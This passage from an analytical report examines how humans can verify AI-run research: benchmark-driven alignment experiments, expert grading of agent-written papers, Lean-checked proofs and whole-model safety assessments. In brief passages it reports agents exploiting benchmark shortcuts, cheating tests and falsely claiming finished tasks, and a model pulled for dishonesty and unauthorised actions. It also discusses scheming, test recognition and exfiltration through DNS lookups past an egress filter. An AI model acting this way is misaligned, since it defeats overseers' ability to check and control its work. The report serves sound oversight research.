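The optimistic conclusion is that a good score lets one human decision validate thousands of experiments. Once people have checked the score, they only need to look closely at the winning methods. Human effort then depends on how many scores the field needs rather than how many experiments the agents run, so Amdahl's law no longer limits the work in the same way. Chen and colleagues also consider this kind of research comparatively safe to automate. They cite the argument of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that an automated researcher is dangerous where people's flawed judgement lets its errors pass, and say that in their own study an objective benchmark decides whether a fix works.

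On a pessimistic view, people have only moved their flawed judgement into the choice of benchmark, where nobody looks at it again. A mistake in the score affects every method the agents develop with it, whereas a mistake in reviewing a paper affects only that paper. Agents that try 150 methods and keep the best are also more likely to find one that scores well for the wrong reason than a researcher who tries four. A benchmark that was good enough for comparing human ideas may therefore not be good enough for agents.

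The evidence supports the optimistic conclusion for failures that researchers already understand and can measure in several independent ways. For these failures, the methods mostly passed tests that the agents had not optimised for. This approach does save human time, but checking takes more than one decision. Wen and colleagues had to keep patching their environment, so human effort grew with the number of shortcuts the agents found. The pessimistic conclusion is more convincing when there is only one benchmark, or when nobody has anticipated the shortcuts. It also applies to overall safety, because ten good scores together don't establish that a model is safe. That takes a separate judgement about the whole model.

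The saving may also shrink as AI systems become more capable. Benchmarks become too easy for better models, so people have to choose and validate new ones, possibly for every generation of models. Some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, so agents have no score to improve. Others may appear only when a model works on its own for days. Five agents can train 150 models in 15 hours at 30 minutes per model. If each test took three days instead, the same search would take 90 days unless the agents had more computing power. Chen and colleagues warn that, for this reason, alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

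Anthropic expects evaluation to become the main bottleneck in alignment research. It hopes a weak-to-strong method that worked in every field could help train agents to judge research that has no clear score. The mixed results on coding and the failed trial on Sonnet 4 show that such a method is still far off. Chen and colleagues propose a tool that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test for it. This would save people much of the work of writing benchmarks, but someone would still have to read the examples and the model's responses to confirm that the test provokes the failure.

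## AI-run research projects that experts must judge

The alignment experiments that Anthropic gave its agents had a score to improve, but much AI research does not. Someone has to choose the hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle the question and notice when an approach has failed. An expert then has to read and judge the result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents two projects of this kind. The agents did almost all the engineering without help, but the experts rejected both of the resulting papers.

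### Graders who had already answered the question

Some earlier projects tested AI researchers by sending their papers to conferences for blind peer review. Kirgis and colleagues consider this a weak test because AI can write papers cheaply, so a developer can submit many and report only the acceptances. Conference decisions are also noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

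Their alternative is a "shadow evaluation". They give an agent the main question of a strong paper that is not yet public and ask the paper's authors to grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the findings, and the graders have spent months on the question.

They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One, with authors at the UK AI Security Institute, is about whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. These traits matter for safety because they affect how readily a model cheats or takes unauthorised actions. The other, led by Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, is about an alarm that warns, before anyone knows the right answers, when a model that makes predictions from tables has become less accurate on new data.

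Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenClaw, a general-purpose program for running agents. Each had six days, $3,000 of model use, GPU credit and full web access. They could send drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and to three outside AI reviewing tools. The research team stepped in to fix a bug in OpenClaw, extend the original deadline by a day, and ask for a rewrite because the first versions were unreadable.

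### Why the authors rejected the papers

The personality paper scored 2 out of 6 and the paper on tables scored 1. David Africa, who reviewed the first, objected that the agent had picked its five traits by hand. The agent had also measured them mainly by counting words typical of each trait, after training the model on text full of such words, so the measure was close to circular. According to the paper, changing the weights worked no better than an existing technique.

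Nguyen objected mainly that the agent had tried a few warning signals inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. He called this "proof by example". The agent proposed another alarm instead, but Nguyen thought it repeated published work. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, that alarm scored 0.76 on artificial data and 0.60 on real data. Both reviewers found the writing dense, and both papers broke the conference's page limit.

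The reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents dropped these hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent ruled out six approaches in 14 hours and never changed course, though it had more than 100 hours left. Both finished with over half of their model budget unspent.

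The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

The AI reviews mentioned many of the faults that the experts later raised, but listed them among minor complaints, whereas the experts knew which faults were fatal. A reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well on these two papers, so the result doesn't show that AI reviewers could filter out bad papers for experts. A simple control would be to give the same AI reviewers the original authors' papers and see whether those papers score higher.

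Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had faked or hidden results. Subagents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught the error each time. The experts were therefore judging weak but honestly reported work. The study didn't include a strong-looking paper with a hidden flaw, which would be much harder to judge.

### What two cases can show

To check whether OpenClaw was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent software, with the same time and model budget. This agent had the opposite problem with money, spending the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing. It found and used real data, which the first agent had mostly avoided, but its experiments were again too small and it contributed nothing new. The published reviews by the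 original authors cover only the two Opus papers, so this run is better evidence about the software than about the quality of the research.

The runs show that mid-2026 agents could fail at open-ended research with time to spare, and that two different setups failed in similar ways. Two runs are too few to show how often agents fail. If agents succeeded on half of such questions, both runs would still fail a quarter of the time, and even a 77% success rate is just compatible with two failures at the usual 5% threshold. Before the experiment, twelve collaborators gave a median estimate of 30% that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. At that rate, two failures are about as likely as not, so the result hardly tests their forecast. Nine of eleven collaborators had also expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The agents fixed all but one of their errors,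 which counts against that prediction.

The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The core team also acknowledges that it is known for doubting that runaway AI progress is near. Neither bias seems likely to explain such low scores, because the gap between Nguyen's "proof by example" and a real proof doesn't depend on who wrote the paper. The choice of models matters more. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. They plan to test newer models.

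The study also does not establish how much AI progress requires open-ended research. In an accompanying essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) expect agents to bring quick gains on tasks with a clear score but not explosive progress overall. This is similar to the narrow progress that Cunningham and colleagues describe. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, capabilities research also depends on expert judgement for its less routine work.

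### What judging costs

Kirgis and colleagues say they studied only two papers because grading at this depth takes experts "days on the review". They don't give hours, but if a review takes two working days, or 16 hours, that is four hours more than Leike estimated for all the reviewers of a conference paper together. The time needed to write a paper changes more. In the six days an agent takes to produce one, a full-time expert works about 34 hours, enough to review the output of two agents. On Leike's figures, the same expert could keep up with about 80 human writers.

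Understanding what the agents had done took even longer. The team spent over a hundred hours on the logs, or at least 20 hours for each of the study's five runs, including pilots. The team needed to read the agents' raw records and code to look for faked results, though the experts didn't need this to grade the papers.

Delegation could save expert time even if most agent papers were bad. If one in ten were worth having, an expert would spend 160 hours reviewing for each good paper, compared with the 1,000 hours or more that Leike thinks it takes to write one. On these figures, agents would save time as long as more than about one paper in 60 was good. This assumes that experts can tell which papers are good.

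### Expert reviewers under load

Conferences show how the field copes when the number of papers grows faster than the number of people who can judge them. The International Conference on Machine Learning received 24,661 main-track submissions in 2026 and accepted 6,552, according to ICML (2026). The 2025 count was 12,107, according to an official email quoted in a forum post, *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming! Fair or a Total Disaster?*. That count excludes papers rejected without review, so submissions may have slightly less than doubled. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025.

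ICML had over 17,000 reviewers this year. If each paper needs three reviews, each reviewer must write more than four, which takes about 17 hours at Leike's rate. That is bearable once a year, but researchers get similar requests from other conferences. Su and Su write in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that the pool of good reviewers has grown much more slowly than submissions. NeurIPS (2026) invited 1,021 people to judge this year's workshop proposals and recruited 353.

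ICML now requires every author with four or more submissions to review, and it reserved the right to lower the threshold to three if it ran short of qualified reviewers. This works as long as each extra paper comes with authors who can review, but papers written by agents add to the load without adding reviewers. The conference's chairs already blame generative AI for worsening a flood of near-duplicate papers, according to *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues.

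Overloaded reviewers miss errors. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reports that the company GPTZero analyzed 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and found at least 100 invented citations in 51 of them. At least three reviewers had read each paper. GPTZero sells a citation checker, so it has an interest in finding such errors, and only about 1% of the papers were affected. Software can also catch invented citations easily, so the finding is mostly evidence that busy reviewers skip checks they could do.

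Some reviewers have also handed part of the judging to AI. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports an experiment at ICML that randomly assigned reviewers either to a ban on language models or to a policy allowing limited help. The policies made almost no difference to scores or decisions. But in an anonymous survey with 1,486 responses, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5% of the others admitted a use that their policy forbade. Because the two groups behaved more alike than the rules intended, the experiment provides little evidence about whether AI help changes reviewers' judgements. The violations also mean that a conference can't be sure how much human checking its papers received.

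These figures describe volunteers. AI companies can pay their own staff to check research, but they draw on much the same pool of specialists. The pressure on reviewers also resembles the start of You and colleagues' model of peer review, in which reviewers check a smaller share of claims as submissions rise.

### Testing the human check

Expert approval is good evidence only if experts can tell good work from bad. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of AI systems that do research, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) argue that human review, like any other check, has to be shown to be reliable. Most of the systems they cover involve a person at some point, for example to approve a hypothesis or sign off on code. But if the record shows only that the person approved, nobody can tell how carefully they checked the work.

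Human checking failed in several experiments. In one, people gave feedback to a coding agent after seeing only what its program displayed. The agent never fully completed a task, because the bugs lay in code that its supervisors couldn't see. Once the feedback included the code, the agent's work began to converge on a solution. Other studies found that explanations don't reliably help people decide when to trust an AI's advice, and that people who overrate their own skill reject advice they should take.

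Reviewers of AI research agents often lack the equivalent of that code. Of 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with their code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Also, only 38% reported any method of checking whether their findings were new. Ding and colleagues treat the novelty figure as approximate because two people classifying the same systems agreed less often on it.

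Even fairly good reviewers can accept more bad papers than good ones when most submissions are bad. Suppose one in ten papers by AI agents is sound, and an expert accepts 80% of sound papers and 30% of unsound ones. Out of 100 papers, the expert accepts 8 sound ones and 27 unsound ones, so only 23% of accepted papers are sound. If a second expert with the same error rates independently reviews those 35, the share rises to 44%, but this requires 35 more reviews. A laboratory could measure its reviewers' real error rates by including papers whose quality it already knows, although reviewing them would take some of the time it is trying to save.

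### Four decisions for a person

One way to save experts' time is to ask them only for the decisions that software can't make. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) proposes a framework that does this for research results of any kind. It starts from the observation that a tool checks only what the AI gives it. A statistics package may run a test correctly on the wrong subset of the data, and the output will look just as good as if the subset had been right.

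In their framework, several independent tools check each claim, and an audit compares what the tools ran with what the researcher stated. People step in at four points:

1. Before the run, they state the claims and what would count as success.
2. After the tools finish, they review how the AI interpreted anything ambiguous.
3. After the audit, they decide what to do about each mismatch it found. They can ask for another attempt, accept the result with a label, change the claim openly or give up on it.
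4. At the end, they accept or reject the verdicts and confirm the record of which decisions came from people and which from the AI.

Eigner and colleagues tried the tool stage on two small claims. One was that the largest value of a function is 0.37. The exact value is about 0.3679, so the claim is true if 0.37 is a rounded figure and false if it is exact. The system proved the rounded reading, refuted the exact one, and left the choice to the author. The three tools took about a minute and a half in total, and the author would only need to read a short table.

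This approach would have caught some of the faults in the agents' papers. The audit looks for general claims based on tests of only a few examples, which was Nguyen's complaint. It wouldn't have shown Africa that the five traits were a poor choice, because the framework checks whether a claim holds. It doesn't check whether the experiment was worth doing, which was a large part of both reviews.

Eigner and colleagues suggest that people concentrate on claims where the tools disagree or the wording is ambiguous, and spend less time on the rest. They admit that "a claim misread the same way by every tool will look clean", and that only someone who knows what the author meant will notice. The danger is greater in their current version because the same AI writes the instructions for every tool and carries out the audit. They haven't measured how often every tool misreads a claim the same way,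 or how much human time the framework saves. To measure the error rate, experts would have to read a random sample of the claims that looked clean as carefully as they now read the doubtful ones.

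## Mathematical proofs checked by software

If a claim is mathematical, software can check the whole argument for it, and people only have to judge the claim. Mathematicians call such a program a proof assistant, and AI developers mostly use one named Lean. In the second half of 2026, AI systems produced hundreds of new mathematical results. Some had Lean proofs and some did not, so checking by software can be compared with checking by people.

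### How a proof assistant works

A Lean user writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language that gives every symbol one exact meaning. A small program called the kernel rejects the proof unless every step follows from axioms, definitions or earlier theorems by one of a few logical rules. Only the kernel has to be right, so it doesn't matter how unreliable the person or AI system that found the proof was. A million-line proof takes more computing time to check than a ten-line proof, but no more of the reader's time.

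Until recently, writing proofs that software can check was "excruciatingly tedious" (Cook, 2026, *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*). AI now does much of this work. In September, OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to find a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Writing the proof in Lean and checking it took another 17 hours, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026).

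People still have to check that the formal statement says what they meant. For example, Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and nobody has proved it. Suppose a researcher asks an AI for a proof and gets this:

```
theorem goldbach : ∀ n : ℕ, n > 2 → Even n → ∃ p q : ℕ, p + q = n :=
  fun n _ _ => ⟨0, n, Nat.zero_add n⟩
```

The first line states that every even whole number n above 2 is the sum of two whole numbers p and q. The second line proves it by choosing 0 and n. Lean accepts the proof, which is correct, but the statement leaves out the condition that p and q are prime. In real research, the omission may be in a definition hundreds of lines away. Readers also need to know that the proof adds no axioms of its own and never uses "sorry", Lean's keyword for skipping a step, but software can check for both.

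Lean's public leaderboard of hard problems divides the work in the same way. People review each new problem statement, and software verifies the solutions.

Lean doesn't check whether a theorem is new or worth proving. In August, OpenAI published a 249-page document containing ten results with Lean proofs, described in noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). OpenAI said there had been no progress on the main results for at least a decade. According to Scientific American, experts who read the document found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

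### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a much larger release, with 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. The manuscripts covered 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems. A typical result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

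Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. If each family has one main result, about 216 did not, and OpenAI warned that some of these might contain errors. Lean coverage may have varied by subject. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts related to his field, number theory. He found only seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

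OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company also revised fourteen others, repairing proofs and correcting claims. Lean would reject a step that depended on a wrong sign. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have released the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

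The first errors therefore came to light within a day, but confirming the remaining results takes much longer. Nobody seems to have published a count of the unformalised results that mathematicians have confirmed. Nearly eight weeks after the release, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still put the formalised share at about 42%, although it may have been repeating the October figure. It quotes Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious.

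Experts also struggled to read the manuscripts. One mathematician said that, as a journal editor, he would have put a paper on one of his favourite problems "straight into the bin", according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was more positive and said the papers he looked at cited other authors better than before.

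Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. It would help even more to know how often an attempt to write a proof in Lean exposed an error in a manuscript that had looked right. If 5 in 100 attempts did, readers could expect at least a similar error rate among the manuscripts not yet checked in Lean, and probably a higher one if OpenAI formalised the easier proofs first.

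Several mathematicians also doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. An AI that chooses its own questions can produce true theorems faster than people can check whether they are useful.

### Checking the famous problems

The September result concerns the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. It shows that a fluid obeying the equations can develop a singularity, where the solution breaks down, when a smooth outside force drives it. It does not cover the case without an outside force, which is what most people mean by the Navier–Stokes problem.

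OpenAI released the Lean proof and a written paper on 8 September. Twelve days later, *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) had found no announcement that an outsider had compiled the code, audited its axioms and confirmed that it stated the Clay problem.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) published the most detailed outside study, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, four weeks after the release. They showed that the Lean proof does not match the original paper, and they illustrated the problem with a small example. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of this, based on the incorrect factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The model instead wrote a valid proof with the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted it, which showed that the theorem was true but not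 that the original argument was sound.

In the Navier–Stokes paper, one lemma bounds a function and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem uses m + 5, so it proves something weaker. In another case, both the bound and the method of proving it differ. When Bastounis and colleagues pointed GPT-6 Astra to these two passages, it described each mismatch in a little over three minutes, but they found checking by hand "delicate and highly time consuming".

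None of this refutes the main theorem. Anders Hansen, who co-wrote the study, thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI said its models might have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch is a problem for someone who wants to use an intermediate result from the paper, because Lean may never have checked that result, but it is harmless for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

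Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem. That rules out a method that works for every text, but gives little indication of how hard a particular paper is to translate. A reader can reject an ambiguous statement and ask for a clearer one, as with the doubtful programs in the debate about Wentworth's example.

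OpenAI's next Millennium Prize claim went to a committee first. On 26 October it announced that a model had proved the first half of the Yang–Mills problem, which is to show that the theory behind much of particle physics is mathematically sound. Five outside physicists checked that the Lean statement matched the problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The Lean code is about a million lines long. The written proof is 1,147 pages, which the committee said "we do not claim to fully understand". Reading it at ten pages a day would have taken about 23 working weeks. The committee finished its check in about two, though the number of hours it spent is not public.

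On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He posted the proof as code and admitted that he did not yet fully understand it. James Maynard of the University of Oxford said he was 98 or 99% sure it was correct.

The Hindustan Times article *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that specialists had certified the proof. The newspaper's later article, *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, reported that nobody outside the team had yet said they had confirmed that the formal statement matched the real problem. Both may be right if the specialists confirmed only that Lean accepts the code. The later article also covers a new paper by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster on the Navier–Stokes equations without an outside force. That proof depends on a numerical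 certificate they had not yet released.

### Safety claims that can be stated formally

When software checks a proof, people still have to check that the formal statement matches the intended claim, and this takes more work when the claim is hard to state. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in one sentence once a few terms are defined, but five physicists needed two weeks to compare the formal Yang–Mills statement with the original problem. Some safety claims are easy to state precisely, while others may always be difficult.

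Claims about code are the best candidates for proofs checked by software. Suppose a laboratory runs an AI agent behind a program meant to block messages to the outside world. The theorem might be that the program never passes a message to an address that isn't on an approved list, whatever the agent sends. A proof would cover every possible input, which testing can't. But people would still have to check the definition of "message". If it left out DNS lookups, which computers use to turn web addresses into numbers, an agent could hide data in those lookups and the theorem would still be true.

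Bounds on algorithms also suit formal proof. If a monitor inspects a random share q of an agent's actions, and the agent takes k harmful ones, the chance of inspecting at least one of them is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With q at 5% and 50 harmful actions, the chance is about 92%. Lean could check the derivation of such a formula, even for a far more complicated monitoring scheme. Experiments are needed to test whether the monitor recognises the harmful actions it reviews.

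Theories of oversight raise both mathematical and empirical questions. In a debate, for instance, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a less capable judge picks the winner. A researcher might prove that the honest side can always win if the judge never makes a mistake on simple questions. Software could check each step of that proof, however long it was. People would still have to find out, without help from the proof, whether real judges are that reliable.

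Researchers have no agreed formal statement of "this model is aligned". One candidate is that the model never gives a harmful answer in any conversation, but that requires a definition of harm. A list of forbidden words would be precise but nearly useless. Researchers could instead define harm as whatever a second AI model labels harmful, but a proof would then be only as good as those labels. Anyone who knows the Goldbach conjecture can supply the condition missing from that example, but researchers don't yet know how to write down the missing condition for alignment. The overall safety assessment of a model has no clear criterion of success for much the same reason.

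### Can formal proof get round the limit?

The best argument for formal methods is that people don't have to trust whoever produced the proof. A misaligned AI can write a persuasive safety argument that fools a tired reviewer, but the proof checker's kernel will reject any invalid step. The AI could still choose a misleading statement to prove, but reviewers would have much less text to check for deception than in a thousand-page argument. The effort needed to write proofs, which used to make the approach impractical, has fallen sharply. Safety researchers could also design systems to take advantage of this, for example by putting a small program whose behaviour they can prove between an AI model they can't fully understand and the outside world.

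The counterargument is that too little safety research can take this form. The model of research speed gives a rough idea of the effect. It assumed that checking takes 20% of safety work and 2% of capabilities work. Suppose software takes over some of the safety checking, and that work then speeds up along with everything else. The table shows how many years' worth of safety progress accompany ten years' worth of capabilities progress:

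| Share of safety checking that software takes over | s = 10 | s = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| A tenth | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Half | 6.2 | 2.7 |

Even if software took over half of the checking, safety research would fall well behind. The true share is probably much smaller today, because much alignment research consists of experiments on models or arguments about concepts. Formal proof would not close the gap by itself, because it also helps capabilities research, where engineers can use it to confirm that a faster algorithm gives the same answers as a slower one.

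A verified proof may also leave safety researchers without the understanding they need. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, wrote after the Riemann announcement that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things". Mathematicians can accept a theorem now and look for the explanation later, but safety researchers may not be able to wait, because they need to know why a method works to judge whether it will still work on a more capable model.

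Formal proof could remove almost all human checking from some safety work. This would be most valuable for the software that contains and monitors AI agents, where claims can be stated precisely and a single missed bug could be serious.

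## Safety assessments of a whole model

Before releasing a new model, a developer has to decide whether the model as a whole is safe. No proof or single score can settle that, so someone has to weigh many pieces of partial evidence, such as test results, signals from inside the model and experiments on weaker models, and reach one overall judgement. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute argue that AI-run safety research could go badly wrong at this step even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

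### What an assessment has to estimate

Bowkis and colleagues define an overall safety assessment as an estimate of the probability that the next AI agent is not scheming, where scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The assessment can be a safety case, a risk report, a collection of experiments or one person's opinion. It justifies deployment only if the estimated risk is low and calibrated. For example, if assessors give each of a hundred models a 1% risk, about one of them should turn out to be scheming.

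Bowkis and colleagues imagine a developer that uses each generation of agents, together with human researchers, to work out how to align the next. The agents take on more of the research as they improve. If the assessment of a new agent is good enough, the developer deploys it, and it helps assess its own successor. The plan depends on the first agent being trustworthy and on each step being small enough for the current agents to handle. Bowkis and colleagues worry that honest agents could produce research that looks convincing but contains serious errors, so that the developer deploys a misaligned model in good faith. The plan could also fail because agents sabotage the research or because nobody finds a way to align the next model, but they set those possibilities aside.

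Some research tasks have clear criteria for success. Experts agree, for example, on whether a proof is valid or a program runs. Other tasks are fuzzy, because nobody can write down exactly what a good answer looks like. A fuzzy task may still be easy to supervise. Few people could define a picture of a bus precisely, but anyone can recognize one. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgement about it is also systematically wrong.

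An overall assessment contains at least two tasks of this kind. One is measuring the right thing. Nobody can safely give a powerful model the chance to cause serious harm and watch what it does, so researchers study substitutes, such as honesty tests or small models deliberately trained to misbehave. They then have to judge how well the results apply to the real model. The other task is combining the evidence, which takes more than simple arithmetic because the results share methods, assumptions and authors, and so are not independent.

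Scientists usually recover from bad judgement by trying again. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the ether. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. That long error did little harm, but a developer that wrongly judges a dangerous model safe may deploy it before anyone finds the mistake.

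The contrast is too sharp for present models. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that these models often state their intentions in their reasoning or take obviously deceptive actions, so developers get usable feedback. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi recounts the explanation from the company's head of safety systems, who said the model had been less honest with users about its actions than its predecessor and had pushed ahead with tasks without permission. Internal testing caught both faults. The argument is much stronger for a model that could hide such faults or do irreversible harm before anyone noticed them.

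### Why errors in AI-produced research are harder to catch

Human researchers make mistakes too, so the argument needs a reason to expect worse from agents. Bowkis and colleagues give five.

1. **Optimisation pressure.** Developers train agents partly on human approval. Training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't, so the remaining errors are concentrated where reviewers are weakest.
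2. **Alien mistakes.** An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so tip off the model it is testing. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer may not think to look for it. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, which means that a test could give itself away through details no reviewer would check.
3. **Correlated research.** Copies of one agent share weights, training data and habits, so they are more likely than separate human teams to make the same mistake.
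4. **Volume.** Agents can produce far more research than people, so an assessment may rest on a much larger body of evidence, with more hidden connections between its parts. Reviewers under pressure to get through it will also miss more.
5. **Arguments that people can't follow.** A method for aligning superintelligence may depend on concepts that no human reviewer understands.

Extra reviewers would help most with volume. Training might help them recognise alien mistakes, once somebody has found enough examples to teach. But adding reviewers would not catch errors in a blind spot they all share, or let them check an argument beyond human understanding. If Bowkis and colleagues are right, a shortage of reading time is only part of the limit on safety research, and probably the easiest part to fix.

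There is good evidence that agents make serious errors, but it can only include errors that people caught. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished the task in 29% of samples. Neither figure measures how many errors get past reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest measuring this with an experiment in which one team has an agent hide errors in a set of research papers and another team, with its own AI help, tries to find them.

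The problem would get worse as automation advances. At an early stage, people choose what to measure, judge how far the results generalise and put the assessment together. Agents already make small judgements within that work, such as how to build a test scenario or interpret what a model did in it. Later, agents would invent the measures and write the assessments, and people would judge the results, as a funding body does with its grants. A flaw in an agent's measure would then affect every later experiment that relied on that measure.

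### Ten tests that share a flaw

A small calculation shows how much correlated evidence matters. Suppose that, before any testing, researchers think there is a 20% chance that a new model is misaligned. They run ten tests. An aligned model always passes, while a misaligned model slips through each test with probability 0.3. Let p be the initial 20%, and let m be the probability that a misaligned model passes every test. By Bayes' rule, the risk that remains after the model has passed them all is

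p × m / (p × m + 1 − p)

If the tests are independent, m is 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.000006, and the remaining risk is about 1.5 in a million, which almost anyone would call safe enough.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten tests share a flaw that lets any misaligned model through, for example because the model might recognise them all as tests. Otherwise the tests work as before. Then m is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰, which is just over 0.1, and the remaining risk is about 2.4%. That is more than 16,000 times the first figure, even though each test gave the same result. The table shows the effect of further testing.

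| Chance that all the tests share a flaw | Risk after 1 test | After 3 tests | After 10 tests | After 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 0.7% | 0.00015% | Practically zero |
| 1% | 7.1% | 0.9% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 10% | 8.5% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

With a 10% chance of a shared flaw, nearly all the benefit comes from the first three tests, and running ninety more after the tenth adds almost nothing. Adding one test of a different kind, which misses a misaligned model just as often but doesn't share the flaw, would cut the risk from 2.4% to about 0.7%. In AI-run research, agents can easily produce a hundred tests of the same kind, but people have to work out what the first ten have in common.

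The remaining risk also depends almost entirely on the 10% estimate for the chance of a shared flaw, which nobody can measure directly. If one reviewer puts that chance at 1% and another at 10%, their final estimates differ about tenfold, and the test results can't show which is right. The risk also accumulates over generations of models. If a developer accepted an independent 2.4% risk for each of ten successive models, the chance of deploying at least one misaligned model would be about 22%.

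Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example without the numbers, in which ten papers by agents all assume the same theory of why AI agents behave as they do. Real connections between papers can be harder to spot. If someone tosses two fair coins and records whether they match as a third result, any two of the three results are independent, yet together they determine the third. A reviewer who compared papers two at a time would miss a link like this. The connections can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had assumed it couldn't would fail at once.

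An assessment based on a few decisive papers would be easier to check. But if an agent picks the papers, the reviewers have to trust its judgement about which ones matter.

### Discounting what agents produce

One reader of the paper objected that people trust delegated work less than their own. Reviewers will know that some AI-written research is bad, even if they can't tell which papers, so they will give it less weight. Millions of AI-written papers might then persuade them only as much as thousands of human-written ones. On this view, the main danger is a huge loss of productivity rather than false confidence. People who start with different opinions would also keep disagreeing, because the evidence would be too weak to bring them together.

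The objection is a good one. In the ten-test example, it implies that reviewers will arrive at 2.4% rather than 1.5 in a million. But they can only do that if they discount by roughly the right amount. A reviewer who discounts each paper a little and then adds up a thousand of them will still become far too confident, because the shared flaw doesn't shrink as the number of papers grows. And even if reviewers were perfectly cautious, safety research would progress far more slowly than it appeared to, since most of the output would barely count.

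In a reply, one commenter agreed that the difficulty of knowing how much to trust AI-generated research is probably a core problem. The commenter had been building an interface that showed each experiment's hypothesis, let users repeat the experiment with one click, and listed any dataset or assumption it shared with other experiments, so that one bad dataset would cast doubt on everything built on it. No version had yet proved useful enough to replace the commenter's normal way of working.

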